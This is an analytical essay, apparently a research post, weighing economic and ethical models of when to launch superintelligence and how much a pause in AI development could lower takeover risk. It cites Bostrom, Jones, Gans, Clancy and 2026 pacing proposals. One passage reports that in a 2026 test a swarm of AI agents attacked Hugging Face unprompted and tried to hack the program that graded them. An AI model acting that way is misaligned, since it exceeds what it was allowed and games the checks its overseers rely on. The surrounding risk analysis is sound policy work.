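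Bostrom takes more seriously the idea that a life is complete at around seventy and gains little from further years. If so, a launch would bring less benefit, while a catastrophe would still deprive the young of most of their seventy years, so the best launch date would be significantly later. He suspects that people who hold this idea confuse age itself with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People restored to youth would presumably value further years even more.

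Unequal access to the new medicine raises a related problem. One reader asked what would follow if only billionaires got the 1,400 years. In the running example, with Bostrom's hazards, an immediate launch is better on average once a little over 4 percent of people would receive the life extension. Each of the other 96 percent would do better if the launch waited a year, but the few gain so much that their gains outweigh everyone else's losses in the average.

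### The people left out

Many readers objected to leaving future people out of the calculation. Habryka compared this to analysing what someone should do if they do not want to die and do not mind killing others to avoid it. He also argued that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to stake humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. On Bostrom's figures, the gamble is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 3 percent, so they would not justify every such gamble. But a medieval society offered a 5 percent chance of 1,400-year lives should still have taken it, and the people alive today would then probably never have been born.

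Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics. He thinks it might be one part of a more complex view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" of several theories, and that it is useful to examine one part at a time. In earlier papers he examined the impersonal view in the same way, though he considers it even further from how governments make decisions. Governments spend much more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and they leave large debts to later generations.

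Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He thought almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to lead a happy life. Another reader pointed to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest terms. Habryka's distinction still matters because even a modest concern for later generations changes the best date a great deal.

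The reader who found the misprint calculated that, with an initial risk of 20 percent and a decay rate of 10 percent, someone who counts only their own years should wait about 8 months and can then expect 1,120 years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years. The risk would then be 6 percent, compared with almost 19 percent after 8 months. In the running example, where research is slower, the same sacrifice allows a wait of about seven and a half years and lowers the risk from 20 to 13.5 percent.

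Jan Kulveit objected that people now alive also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and the society around them to remain understandable, all of which a count of life-years leaves out. In his view, the surgery comparison ignores the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that the patient would still decide and that his analysis only informs the decision. He expects concern for ageing parents to roughly cancel out concern for children, which favours a later launch. He admits that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he has not done.

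### Accepting a high risk of killing everyone

Some critics reject the calculation because it can favour launching at a risk of up to 97 percent, which they consider reason enough. One reader cited a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 97 percent of people for certain, so that the remaining 3 percent can live for 1,400 years, then scores the same as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should consider the gamble worse, since the 3 percent who survive the certain killing could at least have descendants.

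Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure is only a threshold for when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. His fuller models also consider how people value very long lives, and he separately discusses how gains and losses are distributed. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were identical. The reader pointed out that the timing model can still favour launching at high risks, such as the 32 percent in the worked example.

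Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress also matters for the delay. His formula counts a death from ageing during the wait the same as a death caused by the launch. Readers disagreed about whether it should. One argued that a government that blocks a cure harms the patients who then die, much like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. Another saw the delay as only a forgone benefit, since nobody has a claim against a scientist who retires a year before making a discovery. If deaths caused by the launch count for more than deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented, the threshold is lower and the best wait is longer.

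A failed launch might also leave survivors. Bostrom mentions this as a reason to accept an even higher probability of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Suppose that failure in the running example would kill only half of humanity and the other half would still enjoy the full benefits. The one-year delay then loses 23 expected years per person instead of 13, because research has less danger to remove.

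But survival could also be worse than death. One reader warned that a particular near miss, in which an AI obeys a few powerful people and lets them dominate everyone else forever, is becoming more likely every day. Another thought Bostrom had deliberately excluded such outcomes as too exotic for a paper on mundane considerations, and a third replied that fates worse than death happen every day. Including them could easily change the result. If lives after a failed launch were as bad as lives after a successful one are good, and lasted as long, the highest risk of failure at which launching now is better than never launching would fall from 97 to 49 percent. In the running example, waiting a year would gain about 8 years per person instead of losing 13.

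### Living longer without superintelligence

All of these results assume that people can escape an ordinary lifespan only through superintelligence. Bostrom notes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because no more people would die during that wait than during one of less than ten years today. In the running example, the one-year delay breaks even once other medical advances raise the average remaining life from 40 to about 75 years.

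One reader complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Without an estimate, his main results amount to assuming that it will not happen. Another reader, quetzal_rainbow, pointed to cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. It is a similar gamble on a much longer life, but its failure would not kill everyone else.

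Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He thinks there is at least a fair chance that cryonic preservation has been good enough for eventual revival for decades, but hardly anyone signs up for it, and he sees formidable social obstacles. More people would use longevity medicine, but its progress so far has been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. His more detailed models also support a short pause once the system exists.

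He also warns that longer lives would not make waiting safe. A large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order could kill much of the present population even if humanity later recovered. If people were somehow safe from both individual death and such disasters, he thinks the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to superintelligence.

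## The view that the year should be priced against lost growth

Government agencies in the United States routinely put a price on small risks of death when they write safety rules. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and it lets them measure risk in dollars, the same unit as income.

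Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, applies the $10 million figure to a catastrophe. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head in the United States, about $85,000. The sum is so large because the risk is to all the years a person has left, often forty or more.

In the running example, a year of research removes one percentage point of risk, so the delay is worth about $100,000 to an average American before subtracting its costs. Suppose that a successful launch would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. By the end of the first year, the delay has lowered yearly income by only about $7,000, but the economy stays a year behind where it would have been. After forty years of 10 percent growth, people would be 55 times as rich as today, and a one-year lag would cost each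 of them about $360,000 in that year alone.

The lost dollars add up to far more than $100,000 over a lifetime. But people would lose them when they were already extremely rich, and an extra dollar means less to a millionaire than to a cleaner. The price of the delay therefore depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

The value of the delay also depends on how well the research works. If a year of research removed 1 percent of the risk instead of 5 percent, the reduction would be worth $20,000. Jones finds the same sensitivity when he asks how much money to spend on safety. In his baseline case, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is avoidable, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years. If the spending were one-fifth as effective, the best choice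 would be to spend nothing. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best share of output averages 8.1 percent but is zero in a third of them.

### How long to run a risky technology

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024), examines the tradeoff between growth and extinction. Jones imagines a technology that makes consumption grow at a rate G for as long as people use it, but carries a constant yearly risk δ of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep the consumption they have reached.

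Let u(c) be the value of a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero. Using the technology a little longer adds a risk δ of losing u(c) and raises consumption by Gc, which is worth Gc u′(c). People should stop when the two are equal:

δ u(c) = G c u′(c), or v(c) = u(c)/(c u′(c)) = G/δ.

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, since $10 million spread over forty years is $250,000 a year and average consumption is about $40,000. If the technology brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, G/δ is 10. People should therefore run the technology until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

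How long that takes depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. With today's consumption set to 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c in the first case, 7c − 1 in the second and 6.5c² − 0.5 in the third. Setting each equal to 10 gives Jones's results:

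| γ | Best running time | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

With γ at 1, a one in three chance of extinction is worth accepting to become 55 times as rich. With γ at 2, people stop using the technology after less than five years because life has become too valuable to risk for more consumption. The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2 percent, G/δ is 5, which is below 6, so people should never switch the technology on at any of the three values of γ.

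Rich and poor people would also disagree. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption. They would gain from running the technology for a while even at the 2 percent risk that the average American should refuse.

### The risk worth taking in a single launch

Jones also considers a technology whose risk comes all at once, as in the running example. He assumes growth of 2 percent a year without it and 10 percent with it, then calculates the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching.

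If the technology brings only faster growth, this limit is 35 percent when γ is 1.01, 4.9 percent when it is 2 and 1.9 percent when it is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the last two limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because the value of a year of life has a ceiling when γ is above 1. When γ is 2, the ceiling is 7, so a year of unlimited wealth is worth only a sixth more than an ordinary year in the United States today. Very few people would accept a one in five chance of death for that gain.

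Better medicine changes the result far more than greater wealth does. If a successful launch also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the limit rises to 29 percent when γ is 2. Jones explains that longer lives are measured in the same units as the risk of extinction, so they do not lose value as people get richer.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the limit on acceptable extinction risk. As the discount rate falls towards zero, so does the limit if there are no medical gains, because an endless future is at stake, but with medical gains it can rise above 90 percent. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespan permanently doubles the population, so a utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction. Like Bostrom's simplest calculation, his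 example compares launching now only with never launching.

Jones does not model a later launch, but he notes that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk, and to use his limits once it no longer can. The table below adds a one-year delay to his model, using the running example's 20 percent risk and 5 percent decay rate. The limits are his, and the last two columns are new calculations from his formula. The last column gives the share of the risk that the year of research must remove for the delay to break even.

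| γ | Benefits of success | Highest risk worth taking | Gain from a one-year delay, in years of today's consumption | Break-even decay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Growth | 35% | 3.5 | 1.7% |
| 1.01 | Growth and half the death rate | 57% | 2.0 | 3.7% |
| 2 | Growth | 4.9% | 4.0 | None needed |
| 2 | Growth and half the death rate | 29% | 3.3 | 1.3% |
| 3 | Growth | 1.9% | 4.1 | None needed |
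| 3 | Growth and half the death rate | 26.5% | 3.4 | 1.0% |

The delay is worthwhile in all six cases. In the first, the lower risk adds the equivalent of 5.3 years of consumption and postponing a possible catastrophe adds another 1.2, while the late growth subtracts 3.0. With γ at 2, the late growth subtracts only 0.5. Where no research is needed to justify the delay, a 20 percent risk is so far above the limit that people are better off with another ordinary year even if the technology gets no safer.

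In four of the six cases, launching now is better than never launching, but launching next year is better still. An immediate launch came out best under Bostrom's formula in the same example because the formula uses a higher death rate before the launch, a much larger medical benefit after it, and no discounting.

### When people can stop early

Tom Houlden's 2024 forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds safety research to Jones's first model, in which people choose how long to run the technology. Houlden also assumes the economy grows by 2 percent a year while the technology is off, which makes people less willing to run it. In one case with γ close to 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

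He then considers a six-month pause before the start of a technology that would bring 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers that risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his cases, the pause reduces the value of the future, by up to about 0.4 percent. It helps only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent.

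A high γ thus makes a pause less attractive in Houlden's model, though it made a delay more attractive in the running example. The results differ because Houlden's technology can be switched off. By Jones's stopping rule, people with a γ of 2 would run it for only five years, at a total risk of about 5 percent. Cutting the risk by a tenth would save them half a percentage point. With a γ of 1, they would run it for eighty years, at a total risk of 55 percent, and the same cut would save almost four points. People who value safety highly gain less from research if they can protect themselves by stopping early. If the danger comes all at once at launch, stopping early can't protect them, so the research is worth more to them.

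Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, and his original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years. In August 2025, he reported that an error in the code had made it miss the best solutions. The corrected results show that a pause is worthwhile in certain cases, but the original lengths are unreliable. He cautions against taking any of the figures too literally and adds that a pause makes AI safer only if people invest in safety during it.

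### Waiting to find out

A delay can be valuable even if nobody makes the technology safer, because the technology may turn out to be harmful and people who have waited can still decide not to use it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch one by one to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, the flaw comes to light at a random time, and some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. Each year that passes without a flaw coming to light makes it less likely that there is one.

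In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a flaw is 20 percent at first, and a flaw takes twenty years on average to appear. The chance falls to 19.2 percent after one year without a flaw appearing, 13 percent after ten, and 3 percent after forty. If the damage would be one to five times an industry's output and half of the industries could not switch back, the best plan is to adopt the technology slowly, starting where it would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year.

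If growth is 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth makes waiting more attractive because a more capable technology does more damage if it proves harmful, and because a short delay hardly lowers the value of the future when output grows almost as fast as people discount it. This holds only when the damage exceeds the technology's output; when the damage is smaller, faster growth favours faster adoption.

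The fall from 20 to 19.2 percent works differently from the fall from 20 to 19 percent in the running example. Suppose the technology will either succeed or kill everyone, and a year of testing would expose 5 percent of the deadly versions. People would then cancel the launch in 1 percent of cases and carry on without the technology. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 20 to 19 percent, but the chance of success would stay at 80 percent, whereas research that fixes the danger would raise it to 81.

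The difference in value between fixing a danger and only discovering it depends on what success would bring. On Bostrom's figures, the 1 percent of cases is worth about 14 expected years of life per person if people fix the danger and about 0.4 if they only discover it. For someone with a γ of 2 who expects success to bring only greater wealth, discovering the danger is worth almost as much as fixing it.

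### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that flaws come to light at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) disputes this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He argues that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials but may miss harms that arise from how people respond to a technology. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. If a harm can be discovered only through use, researchers learn nothing about it by delaying the technology.

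His model has two periods, which can stand for this year and next. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 each year and has a 20 percent chance of also causing damage of 4 each year. Using it for a year without knowing whether it causes damage has an expected value of 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. The table gives the expected undiscounted total over the two years, calculated from his set-up.

| What people do in the first year | Expected total |
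|---|---|
| Adopt fully, with no way back | 0.40 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.20 |
| Wait, while tests expose half of harmful technologies | 0.50 |
| Adopt in two thirds of the economy, with no way back | 0.47 |
| Adopt fully, with the option of stopping | 1.00 |

People who wait for tests give up the first year's expected benefit of 0.2. In the second year, they gain 1 if the technology is safe (80 percent of cases) and lose 3 if it is harmful and the tests miss it (10 percent), for an expected total of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Waiting beats irreversible adoption if the tests expose more than a third of harmful technologies.

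If people can stop later and full use reveals any harm, it is best to start at once. They gain 0.2 in the first year and 0.8 in the second, when they continue only if the technology has proved safe. Gans finds that it can then be right to start even if the technology looks harmful on balance, because the first year shows whether it is safe. If adoption is permanent, partial adoption is a compromise that reveals some harms while limiting how much of the economy they can damage.

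Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. But if using a technology caused extinction, nobody would survive to learn from it. Partial adoption might not help either, since a system that could kill everyone may need only one user. His argument for speed therefore applies to such a technology only if weaker versions reveal the danger before it becomes lethal.

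Regulators rarely know how a company learns about its own technology or how much risk it will tolerate. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose an adaptive speed limit for this situation, a cap on how fast a technology may grow that regulators can adjust over time. In their model, companies learn both by expanding the technology and by waiting. They prove that the limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company's preferences or way of learning. It is the only rule with this guarantee that is also time-consistent, which means that regulators will have no reason to abandon it later.

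In *Technology Speed Limits*, restraint is valuable because it preserves the option to halt if bad news arrives. A one-year ban followed by an unrestricted launch preserves that option for only a year, while a speed limit also preserves it during the expansion, when many of the harms would first appear. The result does not determine where regulators should set the limit, which the paper leaves to democratic debate.

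In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies bear only part of the damage they risk, so they adopt the technology sooner than is best for society, and sometimes in the wrong industries first. A uniform tax slows adoption but cannot change which industries adopt it first. The alternative is to temporarily ban only the uses that could do the most damage, without delaying the rest.

### Pausing science to postpone a dangerous period

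Clancy (2024) applies the same kind of accounting outside AI in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asking whether faster science is still desirable if it will soon enable more people to engineer deadly viruses. He expects any such capability to bring a lasting rise in the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe, and he compares the expected harm with the gains in income and health that science has brought in the past.

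In this setting, a year's pause in science might only delay the dangerous period by a year without making it safer. The world would then avoid one year of the added deaths, but everyone would be a year behind in income and medicine. Clancy estimates that the benefit equals the loss when the new dangers would kill about 0.15 percent of the population a year, provided that they could not end civilisation. That is about 12 million deaths a year at the present world population.

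Clancy bases his estimate of the danger on a tournament in which 170 people debated and revised their forecasts. About half were experts in the relevant fields, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave an 8 percent chance that by 2050 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 1.5 percent. Clancy concludes that the forecasts imply yearly deaths well below the break-even level, so a general pause would do more harm than good.

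The risk of extinction makes the answer much less certain. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, anyone who accepts the experts' figures and values the long-run future at more than a hundred years of present wellbeing should oppose speeding up science. On the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the same conclusion to hold.

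A pause might also prevent some deaths instead of only delaying them. Clancy considers the possibility that AI, developing largely outside academic science, could produce defences against engineered viruses before terrorists can make them. The break-even risk would then be lower.

### From small risks to extinction

A price based on small changes in risk may not apply to extinction. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may not have the $100,000 needed to avoid a 1 percent chance at the same rate, and would be very unlikely to accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

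A rough calculation for Jones's baseline case suggests spending 40 percent of output on safety. It ignores the fact that as people spend more, each remaining dollar is worth more to them and each further dollar removes less risk. Jones's spending model includes both effects, which lowers the best share to 15.8 percent, still a very large amount.

Jones also compares the result with people's response to a large, real risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up almost 4 percent of output when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If their precautions averted about that much mortality, they paid around $11,000 per percentage point, a ninth of what the $10 million figure implies. However, nobody designed those cutbacks to match what people were willing to pay, and Jones doubts that 4 percent was the right amount.

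Extinction also differs in kind from other deaths, but Jones's models, like Bostrom's formula, treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view would lower the risks worth taking. His baseline also leaves out later generations. Including a future population only as large as today's raises the best spending share from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

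Leaving out later generations therefore makes delay look less valuable than it is, while the Covid-19 comparison suggests that the assumed value of life may be too high. If that value is halved, the one-year delay in the running example remains worthwhile in all six cases, but the gain shrinks from 2.0 to 0.2 years of consumption when γ is 1.01 and success also halves the death rate.

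## The view that a year during rapid AI progress removes much of the risk

In the running example, each year of research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk. In 2026, several people close to the AI industry argued that one particular year could remove far more. They expect AI systems to fully automate software engineering, perhaps within a few years, and to surpass top human experts at nearly everything a year or two later. They argue that an extra year around this takeoff period would be unusually valuable because researchers would finally have dangerous systems to study.

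### What the extra time is for

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank Institute for Progress. Amodei took up the term in September. He thinks a pause made little sense when first proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and what happens when people build it badly.

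Two developments convinced Amodei to slow down. First, AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and he has seen much faster progress since about the summer of 2026. Second, in a test that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

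The Indian Express reports that he would use an extra year or two to improve how companies are run, work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), and do more testing. He also wants to give the public time to decide how society should use the technology.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, relies more on help from AI itself. It argues that a slower takeoff allows more safety work in total and gives researchers more time with systems smart enough to help with alignment and governance. It also proposes using the time to protect AI models from theft and improve institutions.

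Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, wants to slow down now so that people can slow down later. Christiano helped invent a standard method for training AI models on human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He thinks building AI as fast as possible would carry roughly a 50 percent risk of an AI takeover. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his explanation of why it would be hard to delay later. If a company built a very powerful system today and held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance that someone would steal or leak it. Christiano also doubts that anyone's risk assessments are good enough to show when things start to go wrong. He therefore wants to pause progress on the most advanced AI until security and alignment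 are ready.

This complicates the running example, in which the makers of a technology wait a year before launching it. If thieves can launch it during that year, the makers need better security before they can wait.

### Where the year could come from

The AI Futures Project bases its figure of a year on how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead over China. It puts the lead in capabilities at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

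In August, the group proposed several ways to use this lead. The simplest is a temporary halt, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. A milder rule would reserve, for example, 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Alternatively, companies could keep developing AI but automate the research only with models at least nine months old. The group's ideal option at the time was a direct limit on risk. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the probability that it would cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that probability to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

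*AI 2040: Plan A*, an earlier proposal from the same group, is much more ambitious. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers want to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group and discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast, thinks that without such a delay, the disruption from highly capable AI would outweigh its benefits. A delay this long requires an agreement with China, which the AI Futures Project thinks could provide years and potentially decades of extra time.

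An agreement to slow down did not look close in the autumn of 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Beijing dismissed Amodei's call for one as a "Cold War playbook".

The measures that companies and governments are discussing would delay AI progress by less than a year. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei calls a halt to development infeasible and undesirable and proposes, among other rules, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future models. Modelling by Lifland and his colleagues suggests that this would add three and a half to five months to the time before AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day waiting period, which would add about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout takeoff.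 Delaying a single large training run by six weeks while other research continues would add only two or three days.

### From 75 to 40 percent

In an example from the AI Futures Project, takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. With a risk limit, the United States could reduce that risk to about 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. The group offers these numbers only as an illustration and is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

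The example also explains the limit of 1 percent a month. A risk of 40 percent is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or a little under 1 percent per company per month when divided among three companies and 18 months. If the slowdown stretched takeoff to 30 months, the average would be about 0.6 percent.

The group calls a limit of 1 percent enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. But the group thinks even 1 percent might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI changes so quickly.

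### What a month is worth

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan turns these judgments into a model of a single takeoff. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard at every later date by e^(−S). Adding 0.69 to S therefore halves all later hazard, including the hazard from AI models that do not exist yet.

AI poses both a state risk, that models in use will act against their developers' intentions, and a step risk from training stronger models. During a pause in development, the step risk stops but the state risk continues.

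Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, m the knowledge that researchers gain in a month, and w the monthly hazard from existing models while development stands still. A short pause removes a share m of the hazard ahead for each month it lasts, and adds w. The value of a month is therefore

mA − w.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the safety gains outweigh the exposure. Gan identifies this as the same comparison that Binder and Bostrom use to choose a launch date.

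At the start of takeoff, A is 1.386, the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 75 percent risk. The hazard of waiting, w, is only 0.00235 a month, because the first models are much less dangerous than the last ones. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. With m at 0.086, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and its value is

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

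A twelve-month pause is worth less than twelve times this amount, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next month to remove. The effective number of months is

(1 − e^(−12m))/m = 7.48.

The pause therefore lowers the cumulative hazard by 7.48 × 0.117 = 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511. The remaining risk is 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40 percent.

A year of research removes about 64 percent of later hazard. Over the year, researchers add 1.03 to the stock of knowledge, which multiplies the later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.356, and lowers it from 1.386 to 0.493. Exposure during the pause adds back only 0.018.

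The probability falls by a smaller share than the hazard, because when a risk is very high, much of the hazard has to be removed before the odds of survival improve greatly. For example, when the probability drops from 75 to 40 percent, it falls by 47 percent, but the hazard falls by more. When the initial risk is small, the two shares are almost the same.

The 75 percent figure already accounts for the safety research that companies would do anyway. At full speed, Gan's company spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety and learns at the same monthly rate for 18 months. The pause extends this research to 30 months, so the 64 percent is the effect of the extra year alone.

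### The assumption behind the match

Gan chose the learning rate, m, so that the calculation would give 40 percent. He took the AI Futures Project's two risks, assumed that the limit on risk has the same effect as a twelve-month pause at the start of takeoff, and solved for m. He says this equivalence is a modelling assumption. Computing power does not grow during the pause, and development afterwards continues exactly as it would have without the pause.

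Under the limit the AI Futures Project had in mind, companies would slow down when the danger was high, probably late in takeoff. They would also have a reason to choose safer but more expensive designs, monitor their systems more closely and withdraw a model they caught misbehaving. These measures reduce risk even if researchers learn nothing from the extra time.

If these measures account for half of the 1.03 units of protection, the true value of m is half as large, and a year of research alone would leave a 57 percent risk instead of 40 percent. The group does not say how much of the reduction it expects from time and how much from these measures, so the 64 percent figure is uncertain even if both of the group's risk estimates are right.

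The group has since changed its advice. In December, Lifland wrote that this kind of risk-based rule is not the right way to pace AI for now and that he prefers limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China.

### Faster and slower learning

The table uses Gan's formula to show the effect of the same pause at other learning rates, with the full-speed risk kept at 75 percent. The last row uses the running example's decay rate of 5 percent a year.

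| Learning rate | Knowledge gained per month (m) | Later hazard removed in a year | Risk after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the fitted rate | 0.172 | 87% | 17% |
| Fitted rate | 0.086 | 64% | 40% |
| Half the fitted rate | 0.043 | 40% | 57% |
| A quarter of the fitted rate | 0.022 | 23% | 67% |
| Running example | 0.004 | 5% | 74% |

The pause lowers the risk in every row. At Gan's values, it leaves the risk unchanged if research removes just 2 percent of later hazard a year, and raises it slightly if researchers learn nothing. But lowering the risk by 35 percentage points is very different from lowering it by one. The fitted rate is twenty times the running example's, and nobody has measured either rate.

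If research did work at the fitted rate, a year's delay in the running example would lower the 20 percent risk to about 8 percent instead of 19. In Bostrom's model for people now alive, a delay would add about 139 expected years to each person's life, whereas at the slower rate it took away about 13.

What companies do during the pause matters as much as how long it lasts. In Gan's scenario, a company normally spends 50 percent of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent on customers. If it moves the first share into safety research, the computing power for safety grows elevenfold. He assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers can study models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power. The company then learns

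0.5 + 0.5 × √11 = 2.16

times as fast. A year of this removes 89 percent of later hazard and leaves a 15 percent risk. If the company gives customers nothing and puts everything into safety, the risk falls to 9 percent.

Under the simplest rule in the August proposal, however, a company that uses all its computing power to serve customers learns only half as fast as usual. By the same formula, a one-year halt then leaves a 57 percent risk.

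The 15 percent figure assumes that a regulator can tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very difficult, because most research will probably do some of both. It therefore wants companies to publish the work, so that any company doing capability research under the name of safety bears the full cost but shares the benefits with its competitors. Even so, when it models the rule reserving 25 percent for safety, the group assumes that this research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent directly on them.

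The result also depends on whether the lessons from early models still hold for later ones. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because of the same concern. Gan's basic model assumes that all safety knowledge remains useful. If half of it stops being useful between the start and end of takeoff, a year with research computing power moved into safety leaves a risk of about 31 percent instead of 15 percent.

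### Lower estimates of the risk

Many people would reject the starting figure of 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent. The next table applies the fitted learning rate to these figures and to Christiano's estimate of about 50 percent, reducing the hazard of waiting in proportion to the total.

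| Risk at full speed | Risk after a one-year pause | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40.0% | 35.0 points |
| 50% | 22.5% | 27.5 points |
| 25% | 10.1% | 14.9 points |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 points |

A lower starting risk makes a year's delay less valuable, but does not by itself make the delay a mistake. Even if the starting risk is 5 percent and research reduces it at a quarter of the fitted rate, the delay removes about one percentage point of risk, as much as the first year does in the running example.

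These estimates also measure slightly different things. The 75 percent is the risk if AI takes off at full speed over 18 months. A forecast for the whole century also covers futures in which AI develops slowly or people take precautions. Someone could therefore put the risk for the century at 25 percent and still agree that a full-speed takeoff would be far more dangerous.

The learning rate may also depend on why someone's risk estimate is low. People who think alignment is easy may expect companies to solve most of the problem anyway, in which case an extra year of research would add little. Barnett's doubts about a one-year pause, for example, make sense only if research would remove a much smaller share of the risk than Gan's fitted rate implies.

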